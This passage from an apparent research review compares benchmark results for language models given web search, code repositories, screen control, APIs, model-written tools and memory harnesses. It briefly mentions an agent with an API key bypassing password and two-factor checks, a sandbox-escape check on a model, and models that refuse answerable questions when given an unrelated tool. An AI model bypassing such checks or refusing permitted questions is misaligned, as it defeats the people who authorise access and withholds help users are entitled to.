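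GPT-5 scored 59.9% on BrowseComp-Plus when it used Google instead of the fixed collection, about ten points below its score with the better retriever. The fixed collection contains the evidence for every question, because BrowseComp-Plus excludes questions whose evidence couldn't be collected. An ordinary private document store isn't guaranteed to contain the evidence a question needs, so this result doesn't show that such stores generally beat the web.

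Smaller models don't always use a search tool well when they have one. Qwen3-32B searched less than once per question on average, despite instructions to use the tool, while GPT-5 searched more than 20 times. Raising the open model gpt-oss-20b's reasoning effort from low to high increased its searches from about 2 per question to 24 and its score from 13.4% to 34.6%. That gain reflects both more searching and more thinking, and the test doesn't separate their effects.

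### Simple facts and stated confidence

Most questions people ask are easier than those in BrowseComp. *Look It Up* (Kale, 2025) tested GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 with their developers' search tools on 783 factual questions. All the answers predated the models' training cutoffs and appeared in the top one or two Google results. The models decided whether to search and could do so at most twice.

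Search raised GPT-5 mini's accuracy from 52.3% to 84.6%, which cut its errors by 68%. It raised Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy from 41.4% to 74.7%, which cut its errors by 57%. On the questions where Claude searched, 246 answers changed from wrong to right and 26 changed from right to wrong.

Another 288 questions asked about the present, such as who currently holds an office. Kale chose questions whose answers had changed since training, so memory alone can't answer them. With search, GPT-5 mini scored 68.4% and Claude 60.8%. GPT-5 mini didn't search on one question in eight, even though the questions included words such as "currently". Every answer either model gave without searching was wrong.

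Kale puts the extra cost at about one cent per question, which covers search fees but not the additional tokens. The Search Index figure is roughly eight times as high, mainly because its tasks need many more searches and the figure includes the cost of the tokens the model reads. Even these small costs are partly avoidable. In a simulation, Kale allowed a search only when the model's confidence in its unaided answer fell below a threshold. As the threshold rose, accuracy peaked well before every question triggered a search.

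Search may also affect whether users can tell good answers from bad ones. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Kale asked for a confidence score with each answer and measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy. With search on, the gap grew from 0.10 to 0.27 for GPT-5 mini and from 0.14 to 0.26 for Claude. Kale concludes that search makes models overconfident.

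Overconfidence alone can't explain GPT-5 mini's error of 0.27 on these questions. The model was right 84.6% of the time, so even if it had claimed complete certainty every time, it would have been overconfident by only 0.154 on average. Perhaps Kale calculated the error on a subset with lower accuracy, or the model was often unsure of correct answers.

In BrowseComp-Plus, by contrast, calibration improved with the better retriever for seven of nine models and worsened slightly for two. GPT-5's calibration error fell from 24.6% to 9.1%. The BrowseComp-Plus questions are much harder than the other test's, so models that answered from memory had more opportunity to be confident in wrong answers. It seems that search improves accuracy in both tests, but that its effect on calibration depends on the questions.

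### Legal and financial research

Professional research often needs many facts and a judgement about how they fit together. Vals AI's *Vals Web Search Index* (2026) uses 208 legal and 450 financial tasks, all written by experts. A legal answer counts only if it meets every item on the expert's list, and a financial answer scores zero if it misses an essential fact.

Vals AI kept the model and harness constant and compared each developer's built-in search with Exa's search tool, and for one model also with Keenable's. It didn't run any model without search, so the results show how much the choice of search tool matters but not how much search itself raises performance.

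In finance, scores were 6.5 points higher on average with Exa than with built-in search, but in law there was no detectable difference. Within finance, accuracy on market analysis was 36.0% with built-in search and 54.1% with Exa. On financial modelling, where the hard part is building the financial model from the figures, accuracy was just under 18% with both.

| Model and search tool | Score (%) | Cost per task | Time per task |
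|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Keenable | 49.1 | $8.84 | 6 min 35 s |
| Claude Fable 5, Exa | 48.5 | $3.48 | 5 min 52 s |
| Claude Fable 5, built-in | 46.9 | $4.37 | 12 min 22 s |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Exa | 45.2 | $18.97 | 8 min 51 s |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, built-in | 43.6 | $0.95 | 5 min 29 s |
| Grok 4.5, Exa | 38.8 | $0.58 | 1 min 41 s |

These tasks cost far more than factual questions, and almost all of the money goes on running the model. For GPT-5.6 Sol with Keenable, search fees are 41 cents of the $8.84. The same model with its built-in search costs about a ninth as much and scores 5.5 points lower. Its average cost with Exa is so high because it sometimes got stuck in a loop, making more than 1,000 searches in a few runs. Vals AI removed the specialised databases that the original benchmarks provide, such as the one for US company filings, so a professional who has access to them might see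 smaller differences between general search tools.

### When search narrows the gap between models

Search can partly replace memory, so models that remember the least have the most to gain. Suppose a model answers a share m of the questions correctly from memory, and search lets it correctly answer a share s of the rest. Its score with search is m + (1 − m)s. If s is the same for two models, the gap between them shrinks from m₁ − m₂ to (m₁ − m₂)(1 − s). If s is 75%, for example, a 48-point gap shrinks to 12 points.

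The crucial assumption is that s is the same for both models. This is plausible when a question needs only one or two lookups, because most current models can write a reasonable query and copy the answer from a page.

Braintrust's *You.com vs built-in web search* (2026) tested four models with and without search on 1,329 LiveNewsBench questions. Without search, GLM-5.2 scored 2.8%, DeepSeek V4 Flash 8.1%, Claude Sonnet 5 24.7% and GPT-5.6 Terra 50.7%. With search from You.com, all four scored between 79.2% and 84.8%, and the gap between the highest and lowest scores shrank from 47.9 points to 5.6. Search removed between 69% and 79% of each model's errors, and slightly more for the models that scored lower without it. With search, DeepSeek came within about four points of GPT and cost 1.6 cents per question, compared with 4.2 cents for GPT.

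Braintrust sells software for testing AI systems, and its closing advice recommends You.com for questions about recent events, so its claim that You.com beats built-in search calls for caution. But the gap between GPT and Claude also narrowed without You.com, from 26.0 points with no search to 2.4 points with their own developers' search tools, when GPT scored 81.2% and Claude 78.8%.

A more serious problem is that GLM, the weaker model, may mostly have been out of date. GPT's score without search fell from 64% on events in May 2025 to 34% on events in December, which suggests that its training data covered many of the earlier events. GLM knew almost none of them. Search closed a gap in recent knowledge, which is little evidence about models that differ in reasoning. Braintrust also found that search added nearly 5 fewer points on questions that required combining facts or calculating than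 on questions about a single fact.

Independent tests give weaker support. In Kale's test, the gap between the two models barely changed, from 10.9 points to 9.9. In the original LiveNewsBench test, it widened from 18.0 points to 57.5, because search removed 83% of DeepSeek V3.2's errors in thinking mode but only 19% of gpt-oss-120b's. Some models couldn't use the search tool reliably. Kimi K2 Thinking wrote its search requests in the wrong format on 44% of the questions, compared with 0.5% for DeepSeek and Claude.

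In the same test, search let some models with little knowledge of the news catch up. DeepSeek V3.2 in thinking mode scored 10.0% without search, less than half of GPT-5.2's 21.5%, but had the highest score with search, at 84.5%. The small Qwen3 8B rose from 3.5% to 49.5% with search and overtook two much larger models.

When a question requires linking several facts, the share of errors that search removes (s) depends heavily on the model, because the model has to plan the search and recognise promising leads. On BrowseComp-Plus, search with the better retriever removed 60% of GPT-5's errors but only 9% of Qwen3-32B's, and GPT-5's advantage over Qwen3-32B grew from 25 percentage points to 60.

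## How much does access to a code repository or a whole computer add?

A model without access always scores zero on tasks that require it, such as changing a computer's settings. The measured gain from access therefore rises as models improve, whether or not the access itself has become more useful.

More informative experiments keep the model and tasks fixed and compare one way of reaching the outside system with a broader or more convenient one. The result depends heavily on what the more limited access allows. If it leaves out something the task requires, part of the gain is again measured from a baseline of zero.

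### From retrieved files to a working repository

The clearest early example comes from software repair. For *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected 2,294 bug reports and feature requests from 12 popular Python projects. The projects averaged about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines of code, while the accepted fixes changed about 33 lines on average. A model had to write a patch (a list of lines to change) that passed the project's own tests.

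No model at the time could read a whole project at once, so the researchers used BM25, the word-matching retriever, to pick the files that best matched the report. The model then wrote its patch in a single response. It saw part of the code but couldn't choose what to read or run what it wrote. The best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the issues.

Poor retrieval was part of the problem. With a limit of 27,000 tokens of code, BM25 found none of the files that needed changing in almost half of the cases. A higher limit let it find more of the right files, but Claude 2's success rate fell from 1.96% with 13,000 tokens to 1.22% with 50,000. When Jimenez and colleagues gave Claude 2 exactly the files that the accepted fix had changed, it solved 4.8%. Cutting those files down to the changed lines and the code around them raised this to 5.9%.

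The following year, largely the same team let models work inside the repository. In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4 Turbo on 300 of the issues with three degrees of access.

| Access | Issues solved (%) | Average cost per solved issue |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved files, no interaction | 2.67 | $0.13 |
| Linux shell | 11.00 | $1.46 |
| Linux shell and SWE-agent's commands | 18.00 | $1.67 |

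Access to a shell, a program that takes typed commands, provided 8.3 of the 15.3 points gained. The model could use it to list, read and edit files and run the project's code. SWE-agent added a handful of special commands for searching, viewing and editing. The model could already do all of this through the shell, so the other 7 points came from making the same access easier to use. On the full benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo scored 1.31% with retrieved files and 12.47% with SWE-agent.

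The paper also reports a 10.7-point gain over the plain shell, but that comparison isn't quite fair because only SWE-agent had a worked demonstration in its prompt. The gain is 7 points if both agents have the demonstration and about 9 if neither does.

Yang and colleagues removed or changed SWE-agent's commands one at a time and found that the editor mattered most. In a plain shell, changing several lines means either rewriting the whole file or using an awkward search-and-replace command, and neither shows the result. SWE-agent's edit command replaces a range of lines, displays the new version, and rejects changes that introduce a syntax error. Removing this command lowered the score from 18.0% to 10.3%, slightly below the score with the plain shell. With the command but without the error check, the score was 15.0%.

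Some conveniences designed for people did harm. One version of the search command showed matches one by one, as many text editors do. The model tended to look through every match until it ran out of money or context, and its score dropped to 12.0%, compared with 15.7% when it had no special search command at all. Showing whole files instead of 100 lines at a time lowered the score to 12.7%. (One point here is only three issues, so the smaller differences in these tests may be noise.)

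None of these tests measures how much the ability to run code adds on its own, because the model could run code in every interactive condition. In a typical run, the model first wrote a script to reproduce the bug or searched for the faulty code, and then alternated between editing and running Python.

Across the two papers, Claude 3 Opus solved 3.79% of the full benchmark when given retrieved files, 9.39% when given the lines to change and the surrounding code, and 10.46% with SWE-agent. As a rough estimate, showing this model where to look helped nearly as much as letting it work in the repository. But an agent has to find the lines itself, and running code may have helped it do so, so the comparison doesn't show that running code was unimportant.

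Even with access, GPT-4 Turbo's fix was wrong or too narrow in about half of the issues it failed to solve. Today's models are much stronger, so the sizes of these gains are mostly of historical interest, but the difference between having access and having convenient access also appears in newer tests.

### Adding the screen

A shell shows what a program prints, but not always what its user sees. Suppose a character in a platform game jumps onto a platform and falls through it. The game starts normally and a single screenshot may look fine, so the natural way to find the bug is to play the game.

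*CUA-SWE* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this kind of access adds on 105 software tasks. In the code-only condition, models could read and edit the source, run commands and tests, and write their own scripts. In the hybrid condition, they could also see screenshots of the running application and control it by mouse and keyboard. The table gives the results for the strongest model and for one that did badly. "DevOps" tasks involve running and monitoring online services.

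| Model and access | Web (%) | Games (%) | DevOps (%) | Mobile (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, code only | 27.8 | 17.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra, hybrid | 66.7 | 37.9 | 80.0 | 55.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, code only | 8.3 | 6.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, hybrid | 0.0 | 3.4 | 40.0 | 35.0 |

Access to the screen raised Astra's score by an average of 48.6 points across the four areas. More than two thirds of that gain comes from DevOps and mobile tasks, where Astra solved nothing without the screen. In some tasks, part of the specification appears only in the running application. In one, the model has to reproduce the motion of a set of gears from a drawing that the app displays, and a model that can't see the drawing doesn't know what to build.

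The gains were concentrated on tasks of this kind. Where the instructions and source code already specified the correct behaviour, the average change was close to zero, though it varied considerably between models. The 48.6 points therefore mostly measure the value of information that the benchmark's designers made available only on the screen. This situation does occur in software work, but the benchmark can't show how often, so it can't show how useful the screen is in practice.

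Seeing the application can still help with ordinary debugging. In one task, GPT-6 Astra fixed a fault in resizing an object, then dragged the object outside its frame, found that the object could no longer be selected, and fixed that too. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 fixed the resizing, but their patches left the selection fault in place.

Claude Sonnet 5 solved fewer web and game tasks with the screen than without it, dropping from three web tasks to none and from two game tasks to one. These numbers are very small, and the scoring could be partly responsible for the drop. Wang and colleagues count a run as successful only if the patch passes the tests and the record of the run shows valid use of the tools in that condition, so a correct patch can still count as a failure.

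### Three ways to operate a computer

The same choice between interfaces arises when the task is to use software rather than repair it.

A model that controls a computer through its screen and mouse can operate almost any program, but each click is a separate decision that the model can get wrong.

One call through a structured interface can replace a series of clicks. In *MCPWorld* (2025), a testbed for comparing control through calls and through clicks, the harness automatically gets the list of available operations when it connects to an application through the Model Context Protocol.

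A shell is between the two. It lets the model combine many programs and write new ones, but it doesn't help much with software that can only be controlled with a mouse.

Structured interfaces usually offer an agent fewer actions than the screen does. *Build the web for agents, not agents for the web* (2025) points out that a website's application programming interface (API), the set of operations it offers to other software, supports far fewer actions than its pages do. An API can still be as risky as a browser, because an agent with a powerful API key may bypass the password prompts and two-factor checks that would have stopped it in the browser.

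### Adding tools to an agent with a mouse

*OSWorld-MCP* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) tested how much tool calls add when a model can already control the screen. It used 361 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday work in programs such as spreadsheets and code editors. In one condition, the model could use only 11 actions, such as clicking, typing and scrolling. In the other, it could also call tools from a set of 158, choosing at each step between a tool and a screen action. Installing an extension in a code editor, for example, takes at least four steps by mouse and one with a tool.

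| Model | 15 steps: mouse → with tools (%) | 50 steps: mouse → with tools (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.4 → 20.5 | 13.3 → 27.2 |
| OpenAI o3 | 8.3 → 20.4 | 12.8 → 25.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 11.4 → 15.8 | 13.9 → 14.8 |
| Qwen3-VL | 25.4 → 31.3 | 33.8 → 39.1 |
| Seed1.5-VL | 27.9 → 32.0 | 34.0 → 38.4 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30.2 → 35.3 | 40.1 → 43.3 |

The two models that gained most from tools, Gemini and o3, did worst when limited to the mouse and 15 steps. Tools helped them more than extra steps did. For example, o3 scored 20.4% with tools and 15 steps, but 12.8% with only the mouse and 50 steps. Claude gained more from extra steps, scoring 40.1% with only the mouse and 50 steps, compared with 35.3% with tools and 15 steps.

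Almost all of Gemini's and o3's gains came from the 250 tasks where reviewers had judged that a tool would save effort. With a 15-step limit, tools raised Gemini's score from 6.3% to 24.9% on these tasks, while it stayed at about 10% on the rest. Most models also took fewer steps with tools. With a 50-step limit, o3 averaged 32 steps per task instead of 45.

The benchmark probably overstates how much tools from an independent source would add, because some of its tools came from solutions to the test tasks. Jia and colleagues had o3 write programs to solve the OSWorld tasks, kept the 72 that worked, and turned them into tools. They combined these with tools from existing software, then removed duplicates and any that were too specific to one task. This filtering reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

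They also report that models rarely used the tools well. The highest "tool invocation rate" was 36.3%, for Claude. The name is misleading, because the rate counts only tasks that the model both solved and approached in the right way, using a tool where one would help and none elsewhere. It therefore can't exceed the overall success rate, which was 43.3% for Claude. Claude made the right choice in about five out of six of the tasks it solved, so its low rate mainly reflects how many tasks it failed. Because the rate counts only solved tasks, its reported correlation with accuracy is also partly built in.

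Adding tools sometimes lowered scores. By default, the harness offered only the tools relevant to the application in use. When it listed all 158, Gemini's score fell from 20.5% to 15.5%. Merely shuffling the order of the tool descriptions raised the score from 20.5% to 22.7%, so the gains of two or three points on this benchmark deserve some caution.

### Browsers and APIs

On the web, an agent can do better with a structured interface than with a browser alone. In *Beyond Browsing*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4o on WebArena, a benchmark that uses working copies of several kinds of website. One agent could only browse, reading a text outline of each page and clicking or typing. Another could only call the sites' APIs by writing Python code. A hybrid agent could do either at each step.

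| Site | APIs available | Browser only (%) | API only (%) | Hybrid (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab (code hosting) | 988 | 12.8 | 43.9 | 44.4 |
| Map | 53 | 20.2 | 45.4 | 45.9 |
| Shop | 556 | 10.2 | 25.1 | 25.7 |
| Shop administration | 556 | 22.0 | 20.3 | 41.2 |
| Reddit-style forum | 31 | 10.4 | 18.9 | 51.9 |
| All tasks | – | 14.8 | 29.2 | 38.9 |

("All tasks" includes some that involve several sites.)

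In one task, the agents had to find how many changes a certain user had made to a project on GitLab. The browsing agent logged in, found the list of changes and scrolled, but it used up its 15 steps before reaching that user's entries, and answered zero. The API agent fetched the whole list and counted the right entries with three lines of code.

The API agent could also run Python, which the browsing agent couldn't, so some of the 14.4-point difference may come from code execution rather than from the APIs.

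The per-site results are more useful for judging a restriction. Taking the browser away from the hybrid agent would lower its score by about half a point on GitLab, the map and the shop, but by 33 points on the forum, because the forum's API lacked basic functions such as searching posts. The forum had fewer APIs at first, and adding 13 more doubled the API agent's score there from 9.4% to 18.9%. In a sample of 100 tasks from all the sites, Song and colleagues found that half were impossible through the APIs alone. The agent solved 33 of the 50 that were possible.

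Having both API access and a browser occasionally led the agent to choose the wrong one. When asked for the email address of a project's most active contributor, the hybrid agent tried to find it by browsing and failed, while the API agent needed only one call.

### When models write the tools

People wrote most of the APIs in that test, and this work has to be repeated for every site. A model can instead explore a website and write its own tools, each combining a series of clicks into one function. Earlier studies disagreed about whether strong or weak models benefit more from such tools. Lou, Peng and colleagues (2026) tried to settle this in *The Tool Illusion* by running five models in three frameworks, with and without tools. One framework was Song and colleagues' hybrid agent. The other two, WALT and SkillWeaver, use tools written by GPT-5 mini and GPT-4o respectively. The table gives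 WebArena scores without and with tools.

| Model | Hybrid agent, mostly human-written APIs (%) | WALT, tools by GPT-5 mini (%) | SkillWeaver, tools by GPT-4o (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 36.5 → 49.9 | 52.9 → 50.9 | 39.2 → 37.4 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 26.2 → 42.7 | 44.5 → 46.6 | 32.8 → 30.4 |
| GPT-5 mini | 19.3 → 38.9 | 46.2 → 46.0 | 26.0 → 27.3 |
| Mistral Large 3.1 | 16.6 → 31.2 | 35.3 → 40.2 | 23.6 → 22.9 |
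| GPT-5 nano | 10.1 → 22.5 | 24.4 → 28.6 | 11.0 → 13.1 |

The APIs raised every model's score by at least 12 points. Model-written tools helped reliably only when the model using them was clearly weaker than the one that wrote them. In WALT, the three models that scored below GPT-5 mini without tools all improved, while GPT-5 mini barely changed and GPT-5 got slightly worse.

Lou and colleagues then varied which model wrote the tools. On the forum site, GPT-5 scored 47.4% in WALT without tools, 37.7% with tools written by GPT-4o and 48.2% with tools it had written itself. GPT-5 nano, the weakest model, went from 17.5% without tools to 24.6% with GPT-4o's tools and 29.8% with GPT-5's. This supports their interpretation that a model-written tool transfers its author's ability to a weaker model. A stronger model gains little from a fixed procedure it could have improved on.

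Another of their experiments fits this explanation. They rewrote SkillWeaver's tools as plain-language instructions, which a model could follow in part or ignore. GPT-5 did better with the instructions than with the tools or with neither. GPT-5 nano didn't benefit in the same way, probably because it had more trouble turning advice into actions.

The consistent success of the human-written APIs is harder to interpret, because it comes from the framework with the weakest browsing agent. GPT-5 scored 52.9% in WALT with no tools, more than the 49.9% it scored with the APIs in the hybrid agent. WALT shows the model screenshots as well as the page's underlying code, while the hybrid agent normally gives it only text. When Lou and colleagues added screenshots to the hybrid agent, the gain from APIs shrank from 10.9 points to 6.0 on the shop-administration site and from 18.8 to 16.0 on the forum.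 So the APIs do seem to help, but part of their measured gain made up for the lack of screenshots.

Tools also increased average token use in all three frameworks, most sharply in the hybrid agent, which had an average of 437 APIs per site to search through. That agent also needed more steps per task with tools than without. Only WALT, with about eight tools per site, saved steps. SkillWeaver had 88 per site, many of them so specialised that no model called them during the test. One of these searched a shop and marked the results as on sale. Lou and colleagues recommend giving the model simple tools that it can combine, and leaving the planning to the model.

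### Memory without new tools

A model can also score very differently in two harnesses when neither adds a tool. The clearest case is ARC-AGI-3, the puzzle benchmark on which GPT-5.6 Sol did much better in OpenAI's own harness. The puzzles come without instructions, so a model has to discover what each action does, work out the goal, and apply what it has learned to later levels.

Earlier models did very badly at this. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. In some runs, Opus 4.7 passed the first level with a mistaken theory of the rules, then applied the same theory to the next level and got stuck.

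*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a September 2026 test in which ARC Prize ran one model in two harnesses. The Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models, carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own memory features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condense the conversation when it grows long.

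| Reasoning effort | Own notes only (%) | Provider's memory features (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 | 61.5 |

This is a comparison of memory handling, not of tools. Astra faced the same puzzles in both harnesses, but it could use more of its earlier thinking in one than in the other. The headline figures of 62.7% and 99.9% also come from different effort levels. When effort is equal, the gap ranges from 36 points at maximum effort to about 80 points at low effort.

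A plausible reason for the pattern is that a model that thinks longer writes better notes, so it loses less when the harness discards everything else. But when Astra had only its notes, it scored twice as high with no reasoning as at low effort, which doesn't fit this explanation.

Better memory also made the runs cheaper. At maximum effort, the test cost $17,332 with the provider's features and $26,098 without them. Astra used 49% fewer tokens with those features on the games it solved in both harnesses, presumably because it didn't have to work out the same things again.

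Keeping more of the earlier context doesn't always help. SWE-agent shortened all but the last five command outputs to a single line each, and GPT-4 Turbo's score fell from 18.0% to 15.0% when the full history was kept instead. Whether keeping more helps seems to depend on the model and on what the harness preserves.

ARC Prize also ran Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which did add a tool, a sandbox where the model could write and run code. Astra built a small set of programs for each game, including some to read the board, predict the effect of a move and search for a solution. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added others for combat and the guards' patrols, and one to check its predictions against what it saw. ARC Prize found no sign that Astra had tried to break out of the sandbox.

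ARC Prize describes how Astra played in this run but gives no score, so the run doesn't show how much code execution added. It also cautions that the people who set the human baseline had no code interpreter, which makes the run a test of the model and its tools together. Astra scored 99.9% without code, so this benchmark has almost no room to measure a gain from adding it.

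## When does access fail to help, or make results worse?

Some models did worse on MathConstraint with Python than without it, which would not happen if models always left unneeded tools unused.

Tools can do the most harm on questions the model can already answer, because its accuracy can fall much further than it can rise. Most of the experiments below use such questions, so they are better evidence of how access goes wrong than of how often it does in ordinary work.

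### The cost of the calling procedure

Calling a calculator takes several steps, and a model can make a mistake at any of them, even if the calculator never does.

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Are Tools All We Need?*, measured how much this procedure hurts the performance of Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-32B and GPT-4.1-mini. On GSM8K's grade-school word problems, the models had only a calculator. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several passages, they could also search and read the supplied text and compare values. The researchers added distracting text to most of the questions, such as background on the same topic or facts about a similar person.

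They began with plain step-by-step reasoning and added one part of tool use at a time. First they put the prompt into the function-calling format but offered no tools. The resulting change in accuracy is the formatting cost. Then they let the model make calls, but returned a meaningless placeholder each time. The further change is the protocol overhead. Finally they made the tools work, and the change from the placeholder condition is the execution gain. The intermediate scores cancel, so

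accuracy with tools − accuracy with plain reasoning = formatting cost + protocol overhead + execution gain.

Qwen3-4B's accuracy on GSM8K was 85.4% with plain reasoning and 84.8% with the new format. It was 30.6% with placeholder results and 52.1% with a working calculator.

| Task and model | Plain reasoning (%) | Formatting cost (points) | Protocol overhead (points) | Execution gain (points) | Working tools (%) |
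|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen3-4B | 85.4 | −0.6 | −54.2 | +21.4 | 52.1 |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-32B | 91.4 | −12.8 | −27.6 | +24.8 | 75.8 |
| GSM8K, GPT-4.1-mini | 90.7 | −4.0 | −37.9 | +27.8 | 76.6 |
| HotpotQA, Qwen3-4B | 74.8 | −3.9 | −14.2 | +15.6 | 72.3 |
| HotpotQA, Qwen3-32B | 84.2 | −0.2 | −1.9 | +1.0 | 83.0 |
| HotpotQA, GPT-4.1-mini | 87.1 | −1.4 | −0.8 | +1.6 | 86.4 |

Plain reasoning scored higher in every comparison, by 14 to 33 points on GSM8K and by at most 2.5 points on HotpotQA. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the gap is larger on the arithmetic problems because they require a sequence of calculations, so an early mistake in the procedure makes every later step wrong.

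Protocol overhead and execution gain are not fully separate measures, because a placeholder makes the model go through the procedure but also withholds a number the model needs. Any accuracy lost because of the missing number counts as protocol overhead, and again, with the opposite sign, as execution gain. Adding the two columns cancels this effect. On GSM8K the sum is −32.8 points for Qwen3-4B, −10.2 for GPT-4.1-mini and only −2.8 for Qwen3-32B. For Qwen3-32B, the calculator itself reduced accuracy only slightly, and most of the 15.6-point loss came from the prompt format.

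The distracting text doesn't seem to be the cause either, although the paper presents the result as one about distractors. On what appear to be the unaltered GSM8K problems, GPT-4.1-mini scored 93.2% with plain reasoning and 75.4% with the calculator, a wider gap than on the altered problems. The same is true of both Qwen models.

In another condition, the calculator returned the correct final answer whatever the model typed in. GPT-4.1-mini still scored 82.2%, below the 90.7% it had reached by reasoning alone, so on many problems it either didn't use the calculator or didn't report the calculator's answer. With the ordinary calculator, the most common error for all three models was stopping before doing enough calculations to solve the problem.

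Stopping too early is a fairly shallow fault, and Zhang and colleagues partly corrected it. They trained a small classifier to detect when the model was about to finish too soon and make it take another step. Together with a prompt to reflect after each calculation, the classifier raised Qwen3-4B's score on held-out problems from 50.6% to 74.9%, closing about three quarters of the gap to plain reasoning. For GPT-4.1-mini, it closed only about 5% of the gap.

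### Calling tools without needing them

Zhang and colleagues' models had a calculator for problems that they could mostly solve without one. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (Zeng, You and colleagues, 2026) examined this situation in 16 models. Each model attempted the 1,319 GSM8K test problems eight times without tools. A problem counted as simple for a model if the model got it right at least half of the time, and as complex otherwise. Each model then attempted all the problems again with an optional Python interpreter.

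With access to Python, 14 of the 16 models did worse on their simple problems. Gemini 3 Pro Preview fell from 97.97% to 86.48% on its simple problems but rose from 11.91% to 62.86% on its complex ones. It used Python about equally often on both, 0.86 times per simple problem and 0.88 times per complex one, rather than mainly on the problems that needed it.

Sorting problems by their unaided scores exaggerates this pattern. Some problems count as simple because the model got lucky, and their scores would fall in a second test even without a tool. Luck probably explains little of Gemini's drop, because a group that averages 98% can't contain many borderline problems. Combining Gemini's 1,123 simple problems and 196 complex ones avoids the issue, and its overall accuracy fell only from about 85% to 83%.

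Some of the other scores look odd. Without tools, Claude Haiku 4.5 solved only 360 of the 1,319 problems at least half of the time, while the small open model Qwen3-8B solved 1,274. Grade-school arithmetic can't be that hard for Claude, so something else, such as the format of its answers, probably lowered its score. On 50 AIME competition problems that GPT-5.2 could already solve, access to Python cut its accuracy from 99.75% to 52.25%. OpenAI reports that its older o3 model scored almost perfectly on the 2025 AIME with tools, so part of the harm that Zeng and colleagues measured probably comes from their harness.

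The evidence that models call tools needlessly is stronger than the evidence for how much this hurts their results. Zeng and colleagues also estimated how well some models could solve each problem without tools by sampling 1,024 unaided answers. Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 calls per problem even on problems where more than 90% of its unaided answers were right. It often made no calls on problems that it nearly always got wrong without tools.

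They blame this partly on training. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward R, a tool raises the probability of a correct answer by ΔP, and using it adds a cost ΔC, to which training gives a weight λ. A call is worthwhile when

ΔP × R > λ × ΔC.

Developers who reward only the final answer put no penalty on tool calls, so even a slight improvement justifies a call. Under this kind of training, Qwen2.5-7B went from 2.2 to 6.8 rounds of tool calls per problem.

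The inequality explains wasted calls but not lower accuracy. A call that makes a correct answer less likely has a negative ΔP, so it does not satisfy the inequality even when calls are free. A model that makes such calls must also be misjudging ΔP, by trusting the tool too much or its own knowledge too little.

### Tools that are merely available

GLM-4.6, another of the 16 models, used Python on at most 9% of its simple problems, but its score across all of its simple problems fell by 4.98 points. If the Python calls alone caused the drop, more than half of them must have turned a right answer into a wrong one. Perhaps having the tool available changed some answers even when the model didn't use it.

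In *When Tools Get in the Way*, Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) tested this with 500 easy questions in ten subjects. Six models answered each question without tools and then with a tool from the same subject that couldn't provide the answer. For example, a model asked for the euro's currency code might have a currency converter. In a third run, the researchers added an instruction that tools are optional and don't limit what the model may answer.

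| Model | Correct, no tool (%) | Correct, tool available (%) | Called the tool (%) | Correct, tool and instruction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 99.4 | 23.4 | 7.8 | 64.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6 | 59.4 | 19.4 | 93.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8 | 65.6 | 26.0 | 93.4 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 95.8 | 94.6 | 2.4 | 95.2 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 99.6 | 100.0 | 16.0 | 97.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.8 | 38.0 | 76.0 | 83.6 |

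The share of correct answers across the six models fell from 98.2% without a tool to 63.5% with a useless one. Llama often called the useless tool, but Flash-Lite's accuracy fell 76 points even though it called the tool in fewer than one trial in twelve. Flash-Lite correctly identified an anemometer when it had no tool, but replied that it could only provide weather information when a weather lookup was available.

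Paturi and colleagues think some models treat a tool's scope as a limit on what they may answer. Two of their results support this. The losses were largest where the tool's function most resembled the question, such as when a model had a tool for definite integrals and the question was about an indefinite one. The added instruction also raised the share of correct answers to 88.0%, though it gave the models no new knowledge. This behavior may even be sensible, because a shop that gives its assistant only an order lookup tool may want it to decline other questions.

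A successful tool call earlier in the conversation didn't reliably help. With one present, the models recovered 410 of the 1,056 answers they had lost, but they lost 232 others.

The instruction also sometimes discouraged useful calls. On separate questions that needed the tool, GPT-OSS 20B's call rate fell from 94.4% to 72.4%, and its accuracy fell from 84.6% to 79.8%. But Llama's accuracy on those questions rose from 35.0% to 87.2%, so the side effects also depend on the model.

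Each model was given each question only once per condition, and a Gemini model graded the answers, but neither weakness could plausibly produce a 76-point fall. More importantly, GPT-OSS and Grok were almost unaffected, so the fall isn't a general consequence of having tools.

### When search replaces a better guess

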